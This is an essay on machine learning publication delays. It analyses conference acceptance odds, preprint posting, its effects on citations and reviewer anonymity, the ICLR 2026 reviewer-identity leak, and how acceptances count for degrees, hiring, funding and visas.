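Waiting times vary widely around the average. At p = 0.3, about half of papers are accepted within two rounds, or eight months, but 12% still haven't been accepted after two years. The wait from acceptance to presentation is another two and a half months at NeurIPS and more than four at ICLR.

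A faster decision saves authors less time than a slightly higher chance of acceptance. ICLR's cut of 38 days shortens the first wait by about 1.2 months, but later rounds still depend on the gaps between deadlines. Raising the chance of acceptance from 30% to 35% would save almost two months. Neither change would do much for an unlucky author, and luck matters a good deal, since two NeurIPS committees each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at every conference still waits eight months on average.

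The formula assumes every round is the same, but authors revise between rounds, which can shorten or lengthen the wait. If reviews help them raise the chance of acceptance from 30% to 60% after the first rejection, the average wait drops from 13.3 months to 8.7. If revising makes them miss every other deadline, so that g is eight months, and the chance stays at 30%, the average wait rises to 22.7 months. An author who moves to a less selective venue with a 60% chance of acceptance after one rejection also waits 8.7 months on average, but gets a less valuable credential.

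Some authors also give up. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only about a third of NeurIPS's 2014 rejections to other venues, and papers that never appear have no publication lag to measure. The formula is also too optimistic for a group of papers with different chances of acceptance. If half of the papers have a 50% chance in each round and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance is 30%, but the average wait is 24 months. The weaker half would take an average of 40 months, and many of their authors would stop long before that.

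Nobody seems to have published a full set of submission histories for machine learning, but *Scientific Utopia* (2012) lists the psychologist Brian Nosek's own unsolicited journal submissions. Each went to two journals on average, and the 39 that had appeared in print took a mean of 677 days from first submission (median 564). These figures cover one successful researcher in a field with slow journals, so they are weak evidence about conferences, but they show how much time a journal-by-journal figure like Björk and Solomon's can miss when a paper is submitted to more than one journal.

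Journal publication can take longer still for authors who keep resubmitting. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulated journal publishing and found a median wait of 23 months for papers accepted by a top-tier journal, counting only the time at that journal. When simulated authors moved down a tier after each rejection by reviewers until a journal accepted the paper, the median was 30.5 months.

### When results date within months

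Delays like these matter most when results go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve all of the test's environments, while the most capable models available scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

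This took eight months, and the NeurIPS conference is seven months after its submission deadline. Suppose a team tested the models available in March, found that they all failed, and submitted a paper on 6 May. If NeurIPS accepted it, they would present it on 8 December, a few weeks after a model scored 100%. If NeurIPS rejected it and ICLR accepted it, they would present it in late April 2027, almost a year after first submitting it.

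Authors can make limited updates to a paper before publication. At NeurIPS they could add newer results in the rebuttal, and final versions were due on 6 November. ICLR raises its page limit from nine to ten during the discussion to allow for new results. But rerunning experiments on newer models takes time and money, and reviewers judge the paper largely on results from older models. The NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous work protects authors but does not help readers who want to know how models perform now.

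Benchmark scores go out of date faster than most other results. A proof stays correct, and a good explanation of why a model failed may still be worth reading months later. But if a paper's main finding is that current models can't do something, newer models may be able to do it before the paper is presented, so its authors have a strong reason to post it as a preprint.

### Publishing during COVID-19

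Medical researchers needed to share results even more urgently in 2020, and many posted COVID-19 papers as preprints. Horbach studied 669 papers in 14 medical journals and found that the time from submission to publication fell by 49% on average. *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19*, which summarises that result, adds that only papers about COVID-19 were published faster.

This suggests that the journals prioritized some papers rather than becoming more efficient overall. Papers on other subjects didn't benefit everywhere. In *Time from submission to publication in urology journals*, the median time to acceptance was 3.3 months in both 2019 and 2021, while the median time from submission to print rose from 7.5 months to 9.0. Machine learning conferences would find it hard to prioritize urgent papers as the medical journals did, because most authors could argue that their results are urgent.

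Publication later slowed even for COVID-19 papers. *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19* looked at papers on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some researchers proposed as a treatment. In one category, the median time from submission to publication doubled from 50 days in 2020 to 100 in 2022. It rose steadily in another, and the analysis suggests that journals may have been checking those papers more carefully.

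A sudden fall in review time has been a bad sign at several journals, though faster review is not necessarily worse. *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed* (Petrou, 2025) examines Hindawi, a publisher that had to retract papers on a large scale after paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, targeted its special issues. Until 2019, special issues accepted papers about a week faster than regular issues. By 2022 the gap was 56 days, with special issues taking 67 days and regular issues 123. Petrou argued that Hindawi could have seen the problem two years earlier, when the gap had already reached 38 days.

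At *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a computer hardware journal, the median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in the early volumes of 2021. Those volumes contained almost three times as many papers as the early 2020 volumes. *Tortured phrases* (2021), an investigation of strangely worded papers in established journals, presented the drop as evidence of serious problems at the journal.

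Some journals have since chosen to be slower. *Frontiers in Oncology* took 77 days to accept papers in July 2022 and nearly 120 by late 2024. Petrou thinks its publisher added checks after seeing what happened at Hindawi.

*PLOS ONE*, a very large general science journal, slowed down after submissions surged early in the pandemic. Between early 2020 and late 2021, the number of papers under review that were eventually accepted grew from about 6,500 to 9,000. Average time to acceptance rose from 157 days in 2020 to a peak of 221 in January 2023. Editors reduced this to about 180, but the backlog moved to production. Papers took about 235 days to appear in the three years up to 2025, compared with 183 before the surge.

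A conference can't let its queue grow like this, because it sets its decision date in advance. A surge in submissions instead affects other parts of the process, such as the number of reviews per paper, which dropped at ICLR for 2027.

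## Why researchers post before review

Posting a preprint lets people read a paper while its authors wait for a conference decision. arXiv usually puts a submission online within a few days, and ICML and NeurIPS both allow authors to post papers that are under review.

### What authors gain and what they risk

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction, most of them PhD students or professors. Thirteen considered visibility when deciding whether to post. One PhD student posts before a conference because hundreds of papers come out together and attendees are too tired to read them afterwards. Another student described arXiv as "kind of like an insurance", since people in a fast-moving field who need something to cite will cite whatever is available. A professor recruited a student who had already read one of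 her preprints.

A preprint also has a public date, which protects authors from being scooped by another group that publishes the same idea first. One interviewee remembered two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. If either group had waited for a conference, it would have looked as if it had copied the other.

Job applicants have another reason to post. A student told Zhou and colleagues that employers want to read work that is still under review, and that a single paper matters a great deal to a beginner. An assistant professor said that one of her articles took almost two years to appear online after acceptance, which was too long to wait while she was looking for a job.

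Posting also has drawbacks. Reviewers may find out who wrote the paper, which undermines double-blind review. Mistakes become public before any referee can catch them, and ten of the 15 interviewees worried about the quality of what people post. *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025) summarises a survey of researchers by Ni and Waltman, in which respondents worried most about low reliability, sharing results before review and premature media coverage, particularly in the life and health sciences.

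Some authors also fear that a preprint will help a rival. Zhou and colleagues call this a myth, because there is little evidence that it happens and the date on the preprint proves who was first. But the date establishes priority only for the result in the preprint. A larger group could read it and finish the obvious next experiment before the original authors do.

### How many papers appear before the decision

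Sutton and Gong (2017), in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, searched arXiv for 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer science conferences. Under 1% of the papers published in 2007 were there, compared with 23% of those published in 2017. The share was over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science, while researchers in some areas hardly used arXiv. For 17 of the 2017 conferences, Sutton and Gong also checked whether each paper had gone online before its authors learned the decision. The table shows nine of these conferences.

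| Conference, 2017 | Field | Accepted papers | On arXiv at any time | On arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 427 | 65% | 48% |
| STOC | Theory | 98 | 64% | 50% |
| SODA | Algorithms | 182 | 57% | 45% |
| ACL | Language processing | 290 | 46% | 9% |
| EMNLP | Language processing | 303 | 41% | 15% |
| KDD | Data mining | 208 | 25% | 17% |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 661 | 25% | 12% |
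| SIGIR | Information retrieval | 77 | 21% | 0% |
| ICRA | Robotics | 771 | 15% | 11% |

These figures are slightly low because Sutton and Gong counted only exact title matches and looked only at arXiv. They also cover only accepted papers, since most conferences don't disclose rejected ones.

For *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) worked with the organisers of ICML 2021, which let them count every submission. Of the 5,361 papers, 1,934 (36%) were on arXiv before review ended, and about half of these had been posted more than a month before the submission deadline. The 36% figure doesn't mean that posting had declined since 2017, because accepted papers are more likely than rejected ones to have been posted early.

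Early posting seems to have become more common by 2023. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, report that over 25% of the ICML 2023 submissions in their sample were on arXiv before the deadline and over 50% before authors saw their reviews. The share of all submissions was probably lower, because they examined only papers that authors had ranked in the ICML survey and seem to have dated only those they could trace online.

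Jung and colleagues found about half of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 on arXiv (14,012 of about 28,000), but they counted papers posted at any date. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a dataset for 2018 to 2022 in which 1,486 of 8,979 papers, about one in six, were posted before the reviewing deadline. ICLR authors may gain less from posting early because ICLR makes submissions public, without names, during review.

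The most recent figures come from language processing. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) tracked preprinting across 47,000 publications and found that by 2025 the more elite institutions were posting 52% of their papers as preprints, compared with 36% for the rest. There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR in 2025 or 2026.

### Do noise and delay cause early posting?

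Some researchers say they post because review is slow and unreliable. Seven of the people Zhou and colleagues interviewed complained about how long review takes, and eleven about poor or overly strict reviews. One said that authors "don't really have to wait for this kind of random process" before publicising their work.

The most convincing testimony comes from two interviewees who tended to post their papers for CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing, because its reviews take considerably longer than those of other conferences in their field. Their field and habits were the same for every paper, so the length of the wait seems to have affected what they did. An assistant professor also said that she posted more after the pandemic slowed reviewing. But all 15 interviewees were explaining their own choices, and nine of them also described posting as the norm in their community. One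 had picked it up from her adviser without discussing it.

Noise and delay in reviewing don't fully explain why researchers post early. A community's rules and customs evidently matter too, and can outweigh a good deal of delay. ICML and ACL are both yearly conferences that take a few months to review papers and reject most of them, but in 2017, 48% of ICML's papers were posted before the decision, compared with 9% of ACL's. ICML let authors post freely, whereas ACL made them declare any preprint and rejected papers with undeclared ones. SIGIR discouraged posting during review, and Sutton and Gong found no early preprints among its papers.

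Physicists and astronomers have adopted preprints more than any other researchers, yet physics journals were slightly faster than average in Björk and Solomon's comparison. Physicists were already circulating manuscripts among themselves before arXiv existed. They built arXiv around that habit, and computer scientists joined later.

Surveys in other disciplines support publication delay more than random review decisions as a reason for posting preprints. Respondents to Ni and Waltman's survey named free access and faster communication as the main benefits of preprints. *The Emergence of Preprints* (2023) reports a survey in three disciplines in which participants said they posted to make their work known, claim priority, get feedback, spread results faster and benefit science. This list does not include random review decisions, although the survey may not have offered that answer.

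More than half of the ICML 2023 papers that Su and colleagues could date went online before their authors had seen a review, so bad reviews from that round can't be why they were posted. Authors may still have posted because they expected to be unlucky with reviewers, or because an earlier conference had already rejected the paper. In *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020), Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline had higher acceptance rates than newer ones. They suspected that many of the older papers had been rejected elsewhere.

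Competition probably matters at least as much as either. Once rival groups post immediately, waiting puts everyone else at a greater disadvantage, even if conferences haven't become any slower. Interviewees described a fear of missing out that social media made worse. Posting is also free and easy. Yoav Goldberg, a language processing researcher quoted in Feldman, Lo and Ammar's *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018), complained that "there is practically no downside to posting" even preliminary work, and that strong groups in particular used arXiv to claim ideas.

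Publication delay probably makes posting worthwhile, since a preprint would add little if venues published papers within a week. But custom, competition and rules seem to determine whether authors in a given field post early. If so, faster conferences would not end the practice. ICLR's shorter timetable for 2027 would be a chance to test this, though ICLR changed several other rules at the same time.

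### What early posting does to citations

Papers posted early get more citations, but it is unclear how much of the difference posting causes. Feldman and colleagues studied 4,392 arXiv papers published at 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. They compared how many citations papers posted before and after acceptance received in the calendar year after the conference. Because they didn't have every notification date, they treated anything posted up to 28 days after the submission deadline as early.

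Feldman and colleagues' statistical model controlled for the conference, the most-cited author's record and how long the paper had been on arXiv. Each factor in the model multiplies the expected number of citations. The coefficient for early posting was 0.503, so papers posted early received about 65% more citations (e^0.503 = 1.65), with a 95% interval of about 41% to 94%. Feldman and colleagues stressed that this association does not show that early posting caused the extra citations.

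The model does not account for paper quality, and better papers may go online earlier. In their ICLR data, Elazar and colleagues matched each of the 1,486 early papers with a paper that had not gone up early, using 18 features that included topic, length, the authors' citation counts and the standing of their institutions. They counted citations from the day each paper first appeared anywhere, which removed the head start. The early papers still received about 2.13 times as many citations over three years.

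Either those papers were better in ways that the 18 features don't measure, or posting early attracted attention that lasted. Elazar and colleagues assumed the first explanation. Goldberg's complaint suggests the second, because a group that posts early to claim an idea may collect citations that it would otherwise share with a group that waited.

In Su and colleagues' ICML 2023 ranking survey, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. Authors had posted the highest-ranked papers only four days earlier on average, on 4 March 2023 compared with 8 March, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors therefore don't seem to rush their best work onto arXiv and hold back the rest, at least among the papers they post at some point. Selection could still occur between groups of authors. At ICML 2021, authors at higher-ranked institutions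 were somewhat more likely to post early, and their papers may be better or simply get more attention.

An older study of condensed matter physics by Moed, which Feldman and colleagues cite, attributed the higher citation rates of arXiv papers to their quality and earlier appearance, and found no benefit from free access itself. Only an experiment that randomly assigned authors to post early or late could separate these explanations, and nobody appears to have run one. Until someone does, the 65% is better treated as a high estimate of what an author gains by posting.

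### Reviewers who know the authors

A preprint has its authors' names on it, and reviewers can find it. Rastogi and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to the reviewers of ICML 2021, and 269 of the 753 who replied (36%) said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. At a smaller conference on economics and computation, 41 of 97 (42%) had. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to, because searching breaks the spirit of the rules, so the true share may be higher. The question asked about any assigned paper, so the chance that a reviewer searched for a particular one is lower.

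Some reviewers have already come across a paper without searching for it. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML reviewers whether they had seen their assigned papers outside the review process. For papers already on arXiv, reviewers said yes in 635 of 7,594 cases, or 8.4%. If three reviewers each have an independent 8.4% chance of having seen a paper, the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.916³ = 23%. The rate was 10.9% for papers from institutions in the top ten ranks and 7.2% for the others.

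Whether this affects decisions is less clear. Tran and colleagues tested whether ICLR 2020 papers visible on arXiv during review did better than other papers with the same reviewer scores. For Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell together, visibility was equivalent to an extra 0.67 points on the average score. For both the other top-ten universities and those outside the top ten, the advantage was below 0.1 points and could easily have been chance.

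This result may be a fluke. Tran and colleagues tested all of the top ten universities, then singled out the three that had an unusual advantage. Groups chosen this way tend to look more exceptional than they are. The same method gave Microsoft papers a penalty of half a point, which is hard to explain as favouritism towards famous names.

Elazar and colleagues used a longer run of ICLR papers and tried to remove the effect of quality. They looked for a second outcome that would depend on a paper's quality but not on when its authors posted it, and chose whether the paper later became highly cited. In its simplest form, their estimate is

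effect of posting = (difference in acceptance rate) − (difference in share highly cited)

where both differences compare early papers with their matched partners. For example, if early papers were accepted 10 percentage points more often and were 8 points more likely to be highly cited, the method would attribute 8 points to quality and 2 to posting.

Before this correction, early posting appeared to add about 10 points to a paper's chance of acceptance. After it, early posting added less than 4 points in seven of the nine versions tested, which varied the citation window and the threshold for "highly cited". In four of the nine, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. But if early posting itself attracts citations, the correction subtracts too much, and the real effect on acceptance is closer to 10 points.

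They found no sign that well-known institutions benefited most. In one uncorrected comparison, the advantage was 2.4 points for the top ten institutions and about 12 for everyone else, although the margins of error overlapped. Data from ICML 2021 also give little support to the idea that preprints help famous institutions. An institution's rank was slightly less correlated with acceptance among papers already online (0.11) than among the rest (0.16).

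Pranav and colleagues, by contrast, found in about 1,900 peer reviews that reviewers who knew who the authors were gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions. They also surveyed 75 researchers and interviewed 14 members of the community, most of whom agreed that preprinting gives those institutions an advantage.

Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Elazar and colleagues averaged over all early preprints, and in most cases the reviewers had probably not recognised the authors, so even a large effect of recognition would change the average only slightly. Pranav and colleagues looked at reviewers who knew who the authors were, which is the comparison that matters for an author at a less famous university.

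### A ban on posting, and its repeal

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language processing conferences, tried to protect anonymity by restricting preprints. It surveyed its members in June 2017, and about a fifth responded (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017, *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing*). It then adopted an "anonymity period" that ran from a month before the submission deadline until the end of review. If authors posted or updated a preprint under their own names during that time, ACL no longer treated the submission as anonymous. Authors could still post earlier, but those who finished a paper just before the deadline had to wait until review ended.

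The ban mainly targeted the weeks around the deadline, when a new preprint would be fresh in reviewers' minds. Rastogi and colleagues' figures for ICML 2021 suggest that this timing made little difference to whether reviewers had seen a paper. Reviewers had seen preprints posted in the month before the deadline 8.1% of the time, and older ones 8.6% of the time. In the smaller economics and computation community, they had seen recent preprints more often than older ones (24% against 18%), but the sample was small.

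ACL later surveyed its members about letting authors post preprints at any time and mention them on social media. According to its *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy*, this amounted to cancelling the anonymity period. ACL dropped the ban on 12 January 2024, starting with the 15 February deadline. That same day, Elazar and colleagues heard that a conference had accepted their paper questioning the ban's main justification. They wrote that they would probably never know whether the paper had influenced ACL's decision. According to ACL's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024), its ethics committee had sent recommendations about the survey, and some members were unsatisfied with the outcome.

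The new rules put more of the responsibility on reviewers. Submissions must still be anonymous, but authors may post and discuss their work under their own names. ACL asks them only not to overpublicise it, because it needs qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. ACL Rolling Review says it will give priority to reviews by people unaware of the authors' identities. It also offers to publish submissions as anonymous preprints, which let people read the work early but don't help an author looking for a job. In its *Reviewer Guidelines*, ACL tells reviewers not to try to identify the authors and suggests drafting the review before searching for related work.

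A PhD student in language processing told Zhou and colleagues that his group used to post papers once they were accepted, but since the repeal no longer has to wait. This is direct evidence that the rules had delayed some authors from posting, though figures from Pranav and colleagues suggest that researchers at elite institutions have made more use of the freedom to post early.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

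A preprint reveals only its authors' identities, by their own choice. The OpenReview flaw that hit ICLR 2026 exposed both authors and reviewers without their consent. ICLR learned of the flaw on the morning of 27 November 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference by ICLR's count, and was circulating them online. The next day ICLR found that one person had posted public comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers.

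ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. It also received reports that some people may have known about the flaw since 11 November, so tampering could have happened at any point in the discussion. ICLR therefore reset the scores. The program chairs considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that this would create unreasonable extra work and disrupt other conferences. Authors who had already persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, though the new area chairs could still read the exchange. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and began rejecting papers by people who had tried to collude.

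The leak was a reason to protect reviewers' names, but ICLR 2027 will still name every submission's authors once review ends. ICLR says this practice is especially valuable now that AI systems make papers so easy to produce. It argues that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it, whether or not it is accepted.

Staying off arXiv protects authors' anonymity at ICLR only until the decision. If ICLR rejects the paper and they send it to ICML, reviewers there can find the earlier version with the authors' names on it. Authors who expect to resubmit therefore have less reason to hold back a preprint.

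### Papers that never go to a venue

Some authors post a paper and never publish it anywhere else. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, looked for published versions of 141,961 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017. They found 66% under the same title, and used a language model to find another 11% whose titles had changed. The remaining 23% is an upper limit on the share that never reached a venue, since some papers will have appeared in places the databases don't cover or after the search in 2019. It includes both papers that every venue rejected and papers that were never submitted.

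One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed writes three-page policy briefs on AI and law, which he found hard to publish at conferences, so he posts them on arXiv and his own blog. He also thought that companies invest too much in research to accept a rejection and lose their claim to novelty. That is an outsider's guess, but it fits how AI companies announce their models.

Companies usually describe a new model in a technical report or in a system card, a document that covers the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They publish these when they release the model, and a review lasting several months would prevent that. They also leave out details that a referee would want. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no information about the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could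 advise on how to weigh those concerns against scientific openness. These are reasons for secrecy more than for skipping review, but withholding such details makes a paper hard to review.

A company's model report can still go through peer review after it is posted. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted its report on the R1 model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version that September. The preprint had already spread around the world by then, so review helped check the claims but did little to distribute them.

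AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, also publish on web forums. The best known is the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. Its founders argued that a young field without settled methods would develop better through immediate publication, open discussion and ratings from readers than through journals or conferences. Forum posts can also present work that conferences seldom accept, such as half-finished ideas, arguments without experiments and negative results.

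Readers can reply to a preprint within hours, and some replies are as detailed as a conference review. But nobody has to reply, so a preprint without criticism may be sound or may not have had a careful reader.

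## Why acceptance still counts for careers

Many institutions count acceptances when they award degrees, rank departments, fund research or grant visas, because an accepted paper has been reviewed and a preprint may not have been.

### Doctoral degrees

Computer science PhD students at Florida State University can't graduate with preprints alone. *Minimum Satisfactory Progress of a PhD Student in the FSU CS Department* requires a first-author paper accepted by a conference or journal with a grade of B or higher from the Computing Research and Education Association (CORE), which ranks computing venues. An accepted first-author paper can also replace the preliminary exam or the prospectus exam. *Exception to the PhD Student Publication Requirement* lets students ask the department to add a venue to the list of eligible venues if they give reasons.

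The data science doctorate at the University of the Philippines Diliman has a similar rule. Under its *Graduation Requirements*, a candidate must be the primary author of a paper accepted by a journal or conference on the programme's approved list.

Such rules expose students to publication lag, though Florida State's is fairly mild because a grade of B admits less selective venues.

The School of Computing at KAIST, a South Korean technology university, used to require doctoral students to have a paper in a journal or conference that it recognised. For students admitted from 2022, the dissertation committee judges the thesis itself instead, and earlier students can choose either standard. Under *Fall 2023 or Later*, a set of rules for doctoral students at the University of Southern California, faculty review every student twice a year using a CV and a list of publications or other achievements.

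### Hiring, promotion and rankings

The Computing Research Association's guidance favours conference papers, but universities publish little about how they weigh papers when they hire. In 2010, *The Role of Conference Publications in CS* described universities as relying more and more on counts of papers and citations for hiring, promotion, tenure and funding.

*Venue Analytics* (2019) used computer scientists' publication records to predict who held a faculty post, how much grant money they won from the US National Science Foundation, and what the University of California paid them. It scored each venue by its weight in these predictions. The scores agreed closely with older measures of influence, but they can't show whether publishing at a venue helps a career or successful people are more likely to publish there.

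University rankings also give departments a reason to care about venues. CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings*, a widely used website, ranks institutions by "faculty publications at selective conferences", and its machine learning list includes ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It gives every paper equal weight and splits the credit equally among the paper's authors. According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, the site ignores citations because people manipulate them, for instance when universities instruct their staff to cite each other. CSRankings also argues that publication at selective conferences is already a proxy for citations, since papers there are cited much more on average.

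Departments then use CSRankings' choice of conferences. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) puts an asterisk next to the conferences that CSRankings counts. Chinese universities similarly use the China Computer Federation's classification, and China University of Petroleum (2025) circulates a calendar of submission deadlines sorted by Federation class.

Recent changes to these lists have mostly kept venue as a criterion and altered which venues count. Finland's national classification of publication channels limits how many journals and series can reach its higher level. In November 2025 its steering group decided not to count established conferences toward that limit in the 2026 re-evaluation, according to minutes from JUFO (2026), the body that runs the classification.

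### Funders, visas and companies

The sharpest recent change came from a funder, a Chinese science body that boycotted NeurIPS. The conference had announced a policy for 2026 that StratNews Global's *China Science Body Boycotts Top AI Conference* described as effectively barring Chinese companies under US sanctions, such as Huawei, from submitting papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that the organisers later said the rule covered only organisations on one US Treasury list.

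On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, responded with its *Statement* (2026). Applicants for CAST projects can no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their "representative achievements", and CAST has stopped paying for scholars to attend the conference. It still recognises the influence of such papers if China's national societies evaluate them fairly.

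Until then, a NeurIPS acceptance had evidently helped applicants for this funding. The decision came about six weeks before the NeurIPS deadline. Total submissions still rose sharply, though the total doesn't show how Chinese authors responded. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, as writing, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

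Acceptances also help people immigrate. The United States has a residence category for people of "extraordinary ability", who need either a major award or at least three of ten kinds of evidence. USCIS, the immigration agency, tells its officers in *Extraordinary Ability* (2025) to count published presentations at recognised conferences as scholarly articles, one of the ten kinds. Reviewing for a conference counts as another if the applicant can prove that they completed the reviews. A machine learning researcher can therefore get two of the three required kinds from conferences.

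The officer then considers whether the applicant is near the top of the field. Papers in highly ranked venues help at this stage, as do high citation counts. Publication alone doesn't prove that a contribution was of major significance, and a petition can succeed without any articles.

There is less written evidence about companies. StratNews Global notes that companies use NeurIPS to recruit. Microsoft lists its ICLR 2026 papers on its website, and Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research published an announcement titled *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*. Employers evidently think acceptances impress people, but these examples don't show how much an acceptance helps a job applicant.

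### What one acceptance is worth

These institutions are relying on a noisy but still informative signal. The ICLR 2027 simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues accepted 32% of papers, and 58.5% of those were in the top 32% by quality.

Before the decision, a paper has a 32% chance of belonging to that top group. The odds, which are the chance that it belongs divided by the chance that it doesn't, change as follows:

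- before the decision: 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47
- after an acceptance: 0.585 / 0.415 = 1.41

An acceptance multiplies the odds by 3, and a rejection roughly halves them, lowering the probability to 0.32 × 0.415 / 0.68 = 19.5%. The same calculation for the simulated 2023 conference gives a multiplier of 4.4 for an acceptance, so an acceptance was stronger evidence then.

Acceptance is useful evidence for employers because it triples the odds that a paper is among the best 32% of submissions and takes them no work to obtain. If 300 people apply for a job with three papers each, reading all 900 papers at three hours apiece would take 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's working time. One reader would also be less reliable than the conference. In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, a single review correlates 0.44 with a paper's quality, so if one person read every submission and picked their favourite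 32%, about 51% of their picks would belong in the top 32%. For the conference, which has about three reviews per paper, the figure is 58.5%.

The comparison makes conference review look slightly better than it is. A hiring committee can read more slowly than a reviewer, ask the author questions and look for what its own department needs. It can do this for a shortlist, but not for 300 applicants.

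### What a record is worth

An employer can learn more from a list of papers than from one paper, because different reviewers judged each paper and some of their errors cancel. In the simplest case, a researcher's papers are either all in the top 32% or all outside it. If each decision is independent, each acceptance or rejection multiplies the odds that the papers are in the top 32% by some factor.

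| Decisions on one researcher's papers | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the papers belong in the top 32% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 32% |
| 1 acceptance | 3.0 | 58.5% |
| 2 acceptances | 9.0 | 81% |
| 3 acceptances | 27 | 93% |
| 3 acceptances, 3 rejections | 3.7 | 63% |
| 3 acceptances, 6 rejections | 0.5 | 19% |

The 93% figure is too high for a real researcher, because nobody's papers are all of one kind. If the quality of one paper were unrelated to the quality of the next, each of three accepted papers would still have a 58.5% chance of belonging, but all three would belong only 20% of the time. Real records fall between these extremes. Decisions also aren't fully independent, since a researcher who always works on a topic with generous reviewers benefits every time.

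The last two rows of the table matter more in practice. A CV lists acceptances and leaves out rejections, so three acceptances in three attempts look the same as three in nine, even though the first is strong evidence of good work and the second is weak evidence against it. A committee could find some of the rejections through ICLR, which publishes rejected papers with their authors' names, but it would then be penalising authors for choosing an open venue.

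### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Quality in this model means agreement among reviewers. Citations give a partly independent check, though the check is a crude one.

In *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), Tran and colleagues found a sharp divide between the citation rates of accepted and rejected ICLR 2020 papers. Scores predicted citations much less well within each group. The rank correlation between the two was 0.17 among posters, 0.22 among rejected or retracted papers, and indistinguishable from zero among papers chosen for talks. In the NeurIPS 2014 follow-up, scores had also predicted citations better among rejected papers than among accepted ones.

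Review scores help predict citations even among rejected papers. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 to see which ones a conference should accept if it had a few more places. Picking the papers with the highest average scores gave better-cited papers than picking at random. With extra places equal to 10% of the year's acceptances, it also beat favouring papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, by 7.75 percentile points of citations. Favouring those papers did about as well as picking at random. Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and the rest were probably cited less.

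In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), Fan Huang studied rejected ICLR papers that later reappeared on arXiv or at another venue. Those that had scored within half a point of the median score of that year's accepted papers had a median of about 9 citations, while the others had a median of about 5.

Fan Huang also measured whether papers redirected later research, by comparing the work each paper built on with the work that built on it. Accepted and rejected papers had practically the same average on this measure, and reviewers' scores were almost unrelated to it. The measure has limits, since some ICLR best-paper winners scored low despite starting productive lines of work close to their predecessors. Fan Huang suggested that conferences may select for rigour and immediate contribution, which do not necessarily change a field's direction.

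The same study reports that 71.2% of rejected submissions never reappeared anywhere, which seems too high. It matched 27,843 of its 36,113 papers to records in Semantic Scholar. Even if these included every accepted paper, they also included at least 16,600 rejected ones, about two-thirds of all rejected submissions. Some of those records, however, may be copies of the original submission.

Reviewers give high scores to some papers that become highly cited, but reject others. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined 126 ICLR 2025 papers, 13 of them in the top tenth by citations. The ten papers with the best human scores included five of those 13, compared with one expected by chance, though these numbers are very small. *ReviewGuard* (2026) lists highly cited papers that ICLR reviewers first rejected. One is MMBench, a test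 for models that handle images and text, which had an average review score of 5.25 and later received 1,618 citations. As *ReviewGuard* cautions, a high citation count doesn't prove that the reviews were wrong.

Su and colleagues found that authors' rankings of their own papers were linked to citations among both accepted and rejected papers, so these rankings add information that the acceptance decision leaves out.

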